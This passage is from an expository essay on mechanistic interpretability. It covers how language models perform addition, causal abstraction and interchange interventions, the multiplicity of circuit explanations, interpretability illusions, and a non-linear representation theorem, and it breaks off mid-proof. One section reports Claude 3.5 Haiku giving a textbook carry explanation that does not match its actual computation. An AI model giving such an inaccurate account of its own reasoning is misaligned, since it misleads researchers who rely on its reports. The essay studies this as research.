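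The standard for what counts as an error could come from the task, since people who write sums usually want the right answer. It could also come from the mechanism. If a model's parts carry out a procedure for addition, and noise in one step causes the wrong answers, it is reasonable to call those answers errors in addition. Linguists similarly distinguish a speaker's competence from their performance, which includes slips of the tongue. Whether this distinction applies to a language model depends on how the model adds.

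### Three accounts of the mechanism

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model's addition as a collection of separate heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe it as a rotation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes parallel paths, one for the sum's rough size and one for its last digit.

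| Account | Models | Numbers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heuristics | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | 0 to 1,000 in Llama3-8B | Patching and ablating neurons |
| Rotation | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | 0 to 99 | Patching in values from a fitted formula |
| Size and last digit | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 to 99, with 36 + 59 traced in detail | Attribution graphs and interventions |

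All three accounts concern a single forward pass, which is one run through the network to produce the next token. The model answers without writing out steps or using a calculator. A model that writes out its steps can read a carried digit back from the text, so it may add differently.

According to Nikankin and colleagues, most of the computation happens in MLP neurons in the second half of the network, each of which responds to a simple pattern. One neuron in Llama3-8B is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. The neurons' effects add up, so for 36 + 59, a neuron that raises the scores of numbers in the nineties and another that raises the scores of numbers ending in 5 would together raise the score of 95 the most.

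The 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to reproduce most of Llama3-8B's performance. An automatic procedure matched 91% of them to at least one pattern on a list. When the researchers disabled all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and generally fell less on other problems. This supports the claim that the patterns matter. The 91% is weaker evidence, because the researchers wrote the list after inspecting the neurons and counted any overlap above 60% as a match.

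Kantamneni and Tegmark started with the activations instead of the neurons. They found that a number's activations lie roughly on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

activation for a = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Here C is a matrix fitted to the activations, and T is how far one counts before returning to the same point on a circle. Patching the formula's values into GPT-J raised the right answer's score by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 6.13 for an ordinary summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions.

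In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices for both numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, after the algorithm of the same name in small networks. They showed where the helix for the sum appears, but they could not isolate the rotation itself or show how the MLPs produce the helix.

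### Tracing one sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, which show how the parts of a model contribute to its answer on one prompt. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs with 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at once. For a given prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns and corrected the substitute's errors. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, removed weak contributions, and grouped similar features by hand.

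The resulting graph describes the substitute, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress or swap features in the original and check whether the output changes as expected. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose their published examples from those successes. According to Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations have since replicated and extended the method.

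For 36 + 59, one path combines "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". Another combines a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 to get an answer ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Lindsey and colleagues call the features that combine the two numbers "lookup tables" because each links particular properties of the inputs to a property of the answer.

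The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The replacement had the expected effect in a different kind of text, which is better evidence that the feature adds last digits than its activity on "36 + 59" alone.

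### Do the accounts conflict?

Nikankin and colleagues say that language models add using neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say that they use the clock algorithm. Differences between models can't explain the disagreement, because both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. But a neuron that is active for even sums fits both descriptions, because it follows a simple rule and its activity repeats with a period of 2, like one of the circles in the helix.

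*Arithmetic in the Wild* shows how such neurons can work together. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues identified 28 neurons whose activity repeats with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Neurons with the same period push the activations in different directions on the same circle, and the pushes add up to an angle that represents the sum. For 18 + 4, the angle on the period-5 circle represents 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. Disabling the 28 neurons reduced addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the others in that layer reduced it only to 86%.

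Neurons that seem to follow separate rules when viewed individually can therefore be doing addition on circles when viewed as groups. The two accounts are still not equivalent. Nikankin and colleagues argue that wave-like patterns are only part of the mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be one of several methods. Their formula for the sum worked less well in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

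The paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also overlap with the helix, because the last-digit path computes addition modulo 10, as would a rotation on the circle with period 10. The algorithms would still differ, because a lookup table stores a result for each pair of digits, whereas a rotation applies the same operation to all pairs. The methods may exaggerate this difference. A substitute with few active features could make a smooth rotation look like many separate cases, and a fitted wave could make a table look smoother than it is.

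### What wrong answers suggest

Forgotten carries don't seem to explain GPT-J's addition errors. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low, the same error a person makes by adding 36 and 59 on paper, forgetting to carry the 1, and getting 85. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference in how often these errors occurred between problems whose last digits added up to 10 or more, which require a carry, and those that don't. Another 27.9% of the wrong answers were 10 too high, which a forgotten carry can't cause.

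The helix makes errors of 10 likely for a different reason. Answers that differ by 10 are at the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and only 36° apart on the circle with period 100. If each circle scored an answer by the cosine of its angle from the right one, and all four counted equally, the right answer would score 4. An answer off by 10 would score 3.81, and an answer off by 1 would score 1.12. GPT-J's actual scores also tend to repeat every 10 numbers, and are slightly higher for smaller answers.

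Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the model probably goes wrong when it converts the helix into an answer. Their test is weaker evidence for this than it is against carrying, because a wrong angle on the circle with period 100 could produce the same errors while the model is building the helix. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku would also produce errors of 10 if the rough estimate were too far off, while a fault in the last-digit path would produce a nearby number with the wrong last digit. Lindsey and colleagues don't report a survey of addition errors that would test this.

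The errors that separate heuristics should produce are harder to predict, because they depend on which neurons fail. Nikankin and colleagues expected Llama3-8B to have fewer relevant neurons for the problems it got wrong. It had more of them on average, but together they raised the correct answer's score slightly less than on the problems it got right. This result identifies a weakness but doesn't explain why the model gives a particular wrong answer.

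Both groups found the important components using only problems the model answered correctly, so high faithfulness on those problems can't show that the model's wrong answers are failed attempts at addition.

### The model's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The attribution graph for its answer to this prompt contained the same features as the graph for the plain sum, including the rough estimate that the model left out of its explanation. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a different process during training.

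The explanation is partly right, since the graph does include a step that combines 6 and 9, but it is wrong about how the model computes the tens digit. It describes a valid algorithm for addition, so it fits the function but could mislead a researcher about which algorithm the model uses.

### Longer numbers and newer models

Carrying may matter more when a model writes its answer one digit at a time. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports largely independent circuits for the units, tens and hundreds. The researchers changed the units circuit so that the new digits should produce a carry, then checked whether the tens digit increased. They conclude that separate mechanisms probably handle the carry. If so, the units circuit computes addition modulo 10, and only the whole system can compute ordinary addition.

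*The Shape of Addition* (2026) examines sums of several numbers. Activations form a cluster for each digit of the answer, and within a cluster they separate according to the carry from the column to the right. Errors are concentrated between the clusters. This arrangement suggests that carries affect the activations, but doesn't by itself show that later components use the carry. The finding is compatible with the GPT-J result because GPT-J wrote each sum as a single token.

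Most evidence on newer models is about their answers. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how accurately Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet add numbers of different lengths, without tracing how they do it. None of the three accounts covers a model released after 2024, and *Arithmetic in the Wild*, published in 2026, still uses Llama-3.1-8B.

### Adding months

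*Arithmetic in the Wild* also shows that a component can compute a different function from the model as a whole. Asked which month comes six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B should answer February. August is the eighth month, and the model seems to add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 into a month, rather than add modulo 12 to get 2. When the researchers transferred the relevant part of the activations from this question to an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers.

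This lets us locate some mistakes. The model often gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but the same kind of transfer can recover the correct sum, 30. For questions about months that the model answered wrongly, the transfer recovered the correct sum in 63% of interventions. In those cases, we can reasonably say that the model added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month, because we have separate evidence about each step.

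The transfer also made 114 more likely, and sometimes the model preferred it to 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent hundreds in these tasks because it never needs them. The months questions used sums of at most 36, for which ordinary addition and addition modulo 100 give the same result, so answers to those questions couldn't show which of the two functions this part of the model computes.

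## Do tests of causal alignment single out one algorithm?

Several of the addition studies tested a proposed algorithm by replacing activations that might hold its intermediate results. The theory of causal abstraction formalizes this method. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same results as the matching interventions on the network's states. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes activation patching, circuit analysis and several other techniques in these terms. The definition also lets researchers count how many algorithms fit one network.

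### A network that compares two pairs

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task that psychologists give to children and animals to study abstract thought. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one.

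An algorithm for this task needs three gates, each of which returns 1 if its two inputs are the same and 0 if they differ. With A₁ to A₄ for the four objects, each coded as 0 or 1:

B₁ = same(A₁, A₂)

B₂ = same(A₃, A₄)

C = same(B₁, B₂)

Geiger and colleagues also built a small network by hand for the same task. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four ReLU units, and one output. The first hidden layer computes differences:

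h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If x₁ and x₂ are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If not, one of them is positive, and their sum d₁ is the size of the difference. The sum d₂ of h₃ and h₄ does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer holds ReLU(d₁ − d₂), ReLU(d₂ − d₁), d₁ and d₂. The output unit multiplies these four values by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, adds them, and applies ReLU:

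Y = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

When exactly one pair differs, Y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. When neither pair differs, Y is 0. When both differ, the sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. If we read 0 as "yes" and anything larger as "no", the network is right on all 16 inputs.

No single unit corresponds to B₁. The alignment map therefore treats h₁ and h₂ as a group and sets B₁ to 1 when they are equal. It does the same for B₂ with h₃ and h₄, and it sets C to 1 when Y is 0. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm, which the theory permits because an abstraction can leave out detail. It must still satisfy this condition for every intervention i that the map covers:

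τ(state of the network under i) = state of the algorithm under ω(i)

Here τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm.

### One interchange by hand

An interchange intervention on B₁ runs the network on a base input but replaces the value of B₁ with the one it takes on a source input. For example, the base could be (1, 1, 0, 1), where only the first pair matches, and the source could be (1, 0, 1, 1), where only the second pair does.

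| | Base run | Source run | Base run with h₁ and h₂ from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Second hidden layer | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Output Y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Answer | no | no | yes |

In the algorithm, the same exchange changes B₁ from 1 to 0 and leaves B₂ at 0. The two are now equal, so C becomes 1, which means yes. The network and the algorithm agree on this pair of inputs.

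Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such pairs on which they agree. With 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources, there are 256 pairs for each variable. In this network, the IIA is 100% for both B₁ and B₂. For larger networks, researchers estimate it from a sample of pairs.

IIA can rule out an algorithm that computes the right function. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit for the task. One gate compares the first pair, but nothing uses the result, and a second gate computes the answer from all four inputs. If we align B₁ with the unused gate, exchanging that gate's value never changes the circuit's answer, whereas changing B₁ always changes C. The circuit and the algorithm therefore agree only when base and source have the same B₁, which is true of half the pairs, so the IIA is 50%.

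This verdict depends on which alignment maps and interventions we allow. Geiger and colleagues show that the second circuit does match the three gates if an intervention can rewrite a gate's rule instead of just setting its value. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports IIA above 80% even in untrained networks when the maps can be non-linear.

Aligning a trained network with an algorithm usually requires at least a simple map of this kind. In a network that had learned the equality task, earlier researchers found no grouping of individual units that matched the three gates. They did find a match after rotating the activation space, which replaces the units with new axes, each a weighted sum of several units. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation by adjusting it until interventions have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

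### Counting the explanations of one network

Two different algorithms can both have perfect IIA on the same network. To find out how often several explanations fit, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations and test each one.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies for explaining a network. In "where-then-what", researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts, as Wang and colleagues did with indirect objects in GPT-2. In "what-then-where", researchers first choose an algorithm and then look for the places in the network where its variables might be, as in the equality example.

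Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR. For the circuit-first strategy, they went through the possible sub-networks, deleted everything outside each one, and kept the 85 "perfect circuits" that still gave the right answer on all the test data. They then tried to interpret every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, working forwards from the inputs. An interpretation counted as valid if each gate's values were consistent with its neuron's activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total across all the circuits.

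For the algorithm-first strategy, they took two formulas for XOR and tried every way of assigning their intermediate gates to groups of neurons. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, not counting those already covered by a broader mapping. Both formulas had perfect mappings, so the test did not single out one algorithm or one location for it.

The 159 mappings don't show that algorithm-first searches are less ambiguous, because they cover only two of the 56 formulas that Méloux and colleagues list for XOR at this depth. The two strategies also apply different tests. A valid interpretation of a circuit only has to fit the activations in normal runs, while IIA requires the right response to interventions.

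### Do all these explanations differ?

Many of the interpretations arise because activations can be grouped in different ways. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in a second XOR network of the same size. One of the circuit's neurons is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are 1. It computes NAND (false only if both inputs are 1) if the cutoff is −0.003, and NOR (true only if both are 0) if the cutoff is 0.321. The neuron beside it can also be read either way. In 12 of the interpretations the first neuron is NAND and the second is NOR, and in the other 12 they swap.

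Shagrir's three-state device has the same ambiguity, and swapping the names of 0 and 1 doesn't explain it. Méloux and colleagues ruled out such swaps here by always using 1 for the higher activations. Patching might still eliminate some readings by showing how later neurons group the values.

In the algorithm-first results for this second network, four of the 56 formulas had perfect mappings (12 mappings in all), but they amount to only two algorithms if differences in labeling are ignored. One formula outputs 1 when its intermediate gates, OR and NAND, both output 1. Another outputs 1 when its intermediate gates, NOR and AND, both output 0. NOR and AND are OR and NAND with 0 and 1 exchanged at their outputs, so these two formulas differ only in their labels. The other two formulas form a similar pair.

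One of those two algorithms computes XOR from its two intermediate gates, while the other then checks again that at least one input is 1. They also differ in location, since either of two neurons in the first layer can serve as "at least one input is 1". To disable that step, a researcher would have to know which neuron to choose, or whether to disable both.

### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues found more ambiguity in wider networks. When they increased the width of both hidden layers from two neurons to five in networks trained on single logic gates, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy, and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanations. The circuit-first medians are lower bounds, because the researchers tested only circuits that omitted more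 than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

Extra tasks, by contrast, reduced the number of explanations. In networks with three neurons per layer, it fell significantly as the number of gates learned at once rose from one to four, but didn't change significantly between four and six. A network with several tasks presumably has less spare capacity, so fewer of its parts can be left out or interpreted in several ways. The implications for language models are unclear, because they have far more tasks than these networks but also far more neurons.

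Adding noise to the training inputs doesn't remove the problem either. It cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but the total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations for untrained networks that computed a logic gate by chance.

They also tried a somewhat larger network, which learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its layers have 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 units. They searched the final part completely, from the first three-unit layer onwards, and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Any circuit that works in the earlier part can be joined to any of these, so the whole network has either no perfect circuit of this kind or at least 3,209. The search counted only circuits, not their interpretations, and was possible only because the network narrows to three neurons.

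Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear should show why. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines this in pre-trained language models from three families. It starts with the group of neurons a researcher would report for a natural-language question and tests every subset of it. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This suggests that the toy results exaggerate the ambiguity for high-confidence answers, although a search within one group can't reveal alternatives elsewhere in the model.

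Having several circuits matters less if they all do the same thing, as Bayat Makou's copying circuits largely did. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test in each case whether alternative circuits are equivalent.

### Stricter criteria for circuits

Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough to single out one algorithm. In their experiments, selecting for simplicity didn't narrow the candidates to a single explanation, and one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

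"Smallest" also has several meanings, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) separates them with a toy example. Six components each compute a function of two binary inputs, and the network combines their outputs by XOR.

| Component | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | 0 |

Equal values cancel in an XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅. The output is x₂. Hadad and colleagues define four kinds of minimal circuit, from the weakest to the strongest:

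- A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one component that it can't lose. The set v₁ to v₅ qualifies because it fails without v₁.
- A locally minimal circuit fails if it loses any single component. The set v₁, v₂, v₃ qualifies, even though it would still work without both v₂ and v₃.
- A subset-minimal circuit fails whichever components it loses, singly or together. The pair v₂, v₄ qualifies, since x₁ XOR x₁ XOR x₂ is x₂.
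- A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest one that works, which here is v₁ alone.

A search that removes one component at a time can stop at the circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ and miss the smaller one inside it. Subset-minimality is a stronger criterion that avoids this, but five circuits in this network meet it: v₁, and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. Only v₁ is cardinally minimal, but if the network had three copies of v₁, each copy would be. It's also unclear whether v₁ alone is the mechanism, because if someone disabled v₃, the full network would return x₁ XOR x₂, which an account that mentions only v₁ wouldn't predict.

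Hadad and colleagues also want circuits to agree with the full network on more than a list of examples. One of their guarantees covers every input within a set distance of the examples, and another covers every value that the components outside the circuit could take over a continuous range of inputs. They prove both with software for verifying neural networks and apply the method to vision models. They found that even tiny perturbations could break circuits found by a search based on samples. Such guarantees exclude circuits that only work by luck on the test data. But they concern the circuit's output, so they can't distinguish between two readings of the same circuit, such as NAND and NOR for one neuron.

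Méloux and colleagues suggest two other remedies. One is to require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving any components out. The full theory of causal abstraction requires this, but IIA in its usual form does not. The other is to judge explanations by many different tests instead of a single score.

### Interventions that mislead

Counting how many mappings achieve a given IIA, as above, doesn't test whether IIA itself is reliable. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warn in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an intervention can have exactly the predicted effect through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

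Their simplest example is a network with one input x and three hidden units, h₁, h₂ and h₃, which hold x, 0 and x. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output doesn't depend on h₁. They call h₂ "dormant" because it could affect the output but is always 0 in normal runs. The input therefore reaches the output only through h₃.

DAS and similar methods intervene on directions, which are weighted sums of units, and leave everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. Suppose the direction weights h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden units are 1, 0, 1 on the input 1 and 5, 0, 5 on the input 5. Patching from the second run into the first raises the sum of h₁ and h₂ from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each. The hidden units become 3, 2, 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as we would expect if this direction stored the input. But the two runs differ along this direction only because of h₁, which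 is disconnected from the output. The patch changed the output by spreading that difference to h₂.

A cruder intervention, copying h₁ and h₂ completely from the run on 5, doesn't produce the effect. The hidden units are then 5, 0, 1, and the output stays at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The circuit for indirect objects uses a signal about which of the two names came first, and they used DAS to look for a direction that carries it. They searched at the last word of the prompt, both inside the MLP of layer 8, which the original study had given no significant role, and in the residual stream after that layer. They then patched each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders. If a direction carries the signal, patching it should make the model prefer the wrong name.

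| What they replaced | Fall in logit difference | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but replacing one direction in that activation removed almost half of the preference. When the researchers took out the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the effect dropped to 13.5%. They attribute the original effect to a dormant pathway. They find it implausible that the layer instead holds two real signals that normally cancel, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would then need such a pair. The direction in the residual stream passed their further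 tests, so they don't reject the method itself.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) obtained nearly the same figures for GPT-2, with an IIA of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Unlike Makelov and colleagues, they take the 4% to mean that DAS found nothing in the MLP and that there is therefore no misleading success to explain. They distrust logit difference as a measure because it can fall by half without changing any answer, for instance when the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often carry the same signal, so one of them might account for half of the preference without changing the answer on its own.

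Wu and colleagues also argue that the check for dormant pathways can wrongly reject a direction. In the three-unit network, they apply it to h₃, which does carry the input. After they remove the part that the output weights ignore and patch along the remainder, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. If one rescales the remainder to unit length, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5. But the suspect direction also gives 5 with rescaling, and it gives 2.6 without it, so neither version of the check distinguishes the two directions in this network.

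Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this example, because rotating the three axes can make the suspect direction play the role of h₃. Wu and colleagues go further and treat the network as fitting two algorithms, much as x − x + x can copy x in two ways. Makelov and colleagues think the distinction is real in GPT-2, because the rotation there would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. Their argument assumes that the model's components are the natural units of explanation, which the mathematics of causal abstraction doesn't require.

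### Are prediction and control enough?

Méloux and colleagues conclude from this exchange that if an explanation lets researchers predict and control the network, it may not matter that other explanations do too. They interpret Wu and colleagues' defence of DAS as taking this view, although that defence is mostly about geometry and how to evaluate the method. This pragmatic view has precedents in other sciences. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but predict the same experimental results.

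How much this settles depends on what one wants to predict. Patching h₃ changes the output of the three-unit network just as well as patching the suspect direction. But to predict which unit the network can do without, one has to know that the input travels through h₃, because deleting h₃ reduces the output to 0 while deleting h₂ changes nothing.

Geiger and colleagues emphasise prediction on new inputs, since researchers see only a sample of what a system does. The equality network is always right when its inputs are 0s and 1s, but its units accept any number. Given the pairs 0, 200 and 0, 1, both of which differ, it computes 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01 and wrongly outputs "no". It makes this mistake whenever both pairs differ and one difference is more than 199 times the other. A description in terms of the sizes of the differences predicts this failure, but the three-gate algorithm doesn't,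 despite its IIA of 100%.

New inputs can therefore separate explanations that fit the old ones equally well. According to Geiger and colleagues, later work on language models found that locating an algorithm's variables helps to predict behaviour on variants of a task, such as the same price comparison in another currency. The method is less useful for the XOR networks, because their task has only four inputs. Explanations that agree on all four inputs and on every intervention would still fit equally well.

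### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tests whether two networks share an interpretation, rather than choosing among the explanations of a single network. The test doesn't require a description of the interpretation. It uses the same measure as for the sorting and counting programs. This measure compares sets of networks because equivalent interpretations should have the same implementations.

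To produce such a set, Sun and Toneva take a network and alter components outside its circuit. These components shouldn't matter to the behaviour, so the altered network should have the same interpretation as the original. They then measure how well a linear transformation can turn the internal states of one network into those of another. In each round, they check whether the first network is at least as close to its own variant as to the second network, and then do the same for the second. If s is the number of times that a network was closer to its own variant in n rounds, the score is:

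congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. If networks are closer to their own variants in all 20, the score is 0 and the networks are easy to tell apart. If this happens in 10 of the 20, as it would by chance, the score is 1.

Sun and Toneva tried this on the indirect-object task with GPT-2 models and with Pythia, a family of language models of many sizes. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 within GPT-2, 0.92 within Pythia and 0.13 between the two families. Two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can't fully explain why.

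The test doesn't need an algorithm, but researchers need a circuit to know which components they may alter. Sun and Toneva used published circuits. If a network has many adequate circuits, as the XOR networks do, the choice of circuit could affect which variants they produce and therefore the score. Sun and Toneva assume that these variants represent the full range of networks with the same interpretation, and that a linear comparison captures the differences that matter.

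The mathematical guarantees need further assumptions. A small change in the circuit must produce only a small change in the internal states that researchers compare, the two networks' outputs must be similar, and the internal states must reveal the differences between circuits. Under these conditions, Sun and Toneva prove an upper limit on how much two interpretations can differ:

difference between interpretations ≤ spread of the first + spread of the second + difference between internal states + error terms

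The spread of an interpretation is the largest distance between two networks that implement it. Similar internal states are good evidence that two networks share a detailed interpretation, because its spread is small. They are weak evidence for a very general one, such as "it computes XOR somehow", which has a large spread.

Another experiment, by Sun and Toneva, compared naming parts of speech with predicting the next token in GPT-2. The score was 0.48 for next tokens in general and significantly higher for closing brackets and punctuation at the end of a sentence, which depend mainly on grammar. This may show that the tasks share some processing, but it hardly shows that predicting a bracket and naming an adjective use the same algorithm.

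The comparison could save much of the work of studying large models. The scores suggest that the Pythia model with 160 million parameters (weights) handles indirect objects in the same way as the one with 2.8 billion. Researchers could therefore study the smaller model instead, though they would still have to choose among the interpretations that fit it.

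## Can any network be read as running any algorithm?

Several algorithms fitted the XOR networks, but most of the formulas researchers tried on one of those networks did not fit it. Philosophers have defended a much broader claim, that under a loose enough mapping almost any object implements any computation. A 2025 theorem revives this claim for neural networks.

### A stone that adds

As Ma and Kanai summarise it, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. John Searle argued that physics doesn't determine which symbols a physical state stands for, since the same states can be read in incompatible ways. Philosophers call these triviality arguments because, if they are right, saying that something computes means very little.

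A cooling stone can be read as adding the numbers from 1 to 4. A machine that adds them in a loop goes through the running totals 1, 3, 6 and 10. Suppose the stone cools from 40 degrees to 39, 38 and 37. If 40 degrees stands for 1, 39 for 3, 38 for 6 and 37 for 10, the stone has gone through the same states in the same order. With other labels, it would match any other computation with four different states.

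David Chalmers replied that a mapping must also cover what would have happened in other circumstances. If someone changes the machine's total from 6 to 7 after the third step, the machine returns 11. The mapping for the stone doesn't cover this case, but it is easy to extend. If 45 degrees stands for 7 and 44 degrees for 11, a stone warmed to 45 degrees will cool to the right answer.

Chalmers therefore also required the parts of the physical system to match the parts of the computation. As Geiger and colleagues describe his account, a computation's state has several components, each component needs its own physical part, and the causal relations between these parts must mirror the computation's rules. In the adding machine, one part holds the running total and another holds the next number to add, so changing the second part changes the total that results. A stone with one temperature has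 no separate parts to hold the two numbers.

Causal abstraction seems to meet both of Chalmers's demands, because interchange interventions test what the network would have done if a variable had had a different value, and the alignment map assigns each variable its own part of the network. But researchers often recode the activations first, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does by rotating them, and then treat the new coordinates, rather than individual neurons, as the parts.

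### The theorem

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues ask what happens if researchers may recode the activations in any way that loses no information. They write φ for the alignment map, which turns a layer's activations h into an equally long list of new coordinates, and φ⁻¹ for its inverse, which turns them back. An interchange intervention on a variable B then has three steps:

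1. Compute φ(h) for the base input and for the source input.
2. In the base's list, replace the coordinates assigned to B with those from the source.
3. Apply φ⁻¹ to the mixed list and let the rest of the network run on the result.

They prove that with no limit on φ, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
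- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would make the network produce it.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm. Each variable gets a neuron of its own, in the right order, and every layer has at least one neuron left over.
- The network gives the right output for every input.

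The last condition limits the theorem to algorithms that compute the same function as the network, so it doesn't imply that a network for addition also runs a sorting algorithm. But with unlimited maps, causal abstraction can't rule out any algorithm that computes the same function and fits into the network.

Sutter and colleagues consider the other conditions realistic. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all its inputs distinct, but the proof assumes unlimited numerical precision, which real computers don't have. They acknowledge that some networks can't produce every output, although this seems to be rare in practice.

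### How the proof works

A task with four inputs shows the main idea. A network receives two bits and outputs whether they are the same. We number the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 from 1 to 4, and let φ map the activations for input k to the pair (k, k). Each coordinate then identifies the input, so we can look up the value of any variable from either one. Let the first coordinate hold B.

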